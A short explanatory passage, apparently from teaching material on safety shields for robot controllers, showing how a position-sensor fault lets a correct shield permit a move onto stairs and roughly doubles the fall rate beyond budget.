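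A shield with a correct model can also fail because of sensor errors. Suppose a fault makes the position sensor report cell 3 when the robot is in cell 4 on 2% of trips. The shield allows "forward", as it should at cell 3, and the robot drives onto the stairs. Its fall rate rises from 0.02 to about 0.04, which is over budget. If the fault had been present during the trials, these falls would have counted as slips and raised the estimate. A fault that appears later, or that the simulator lacks, does not change the intervals.
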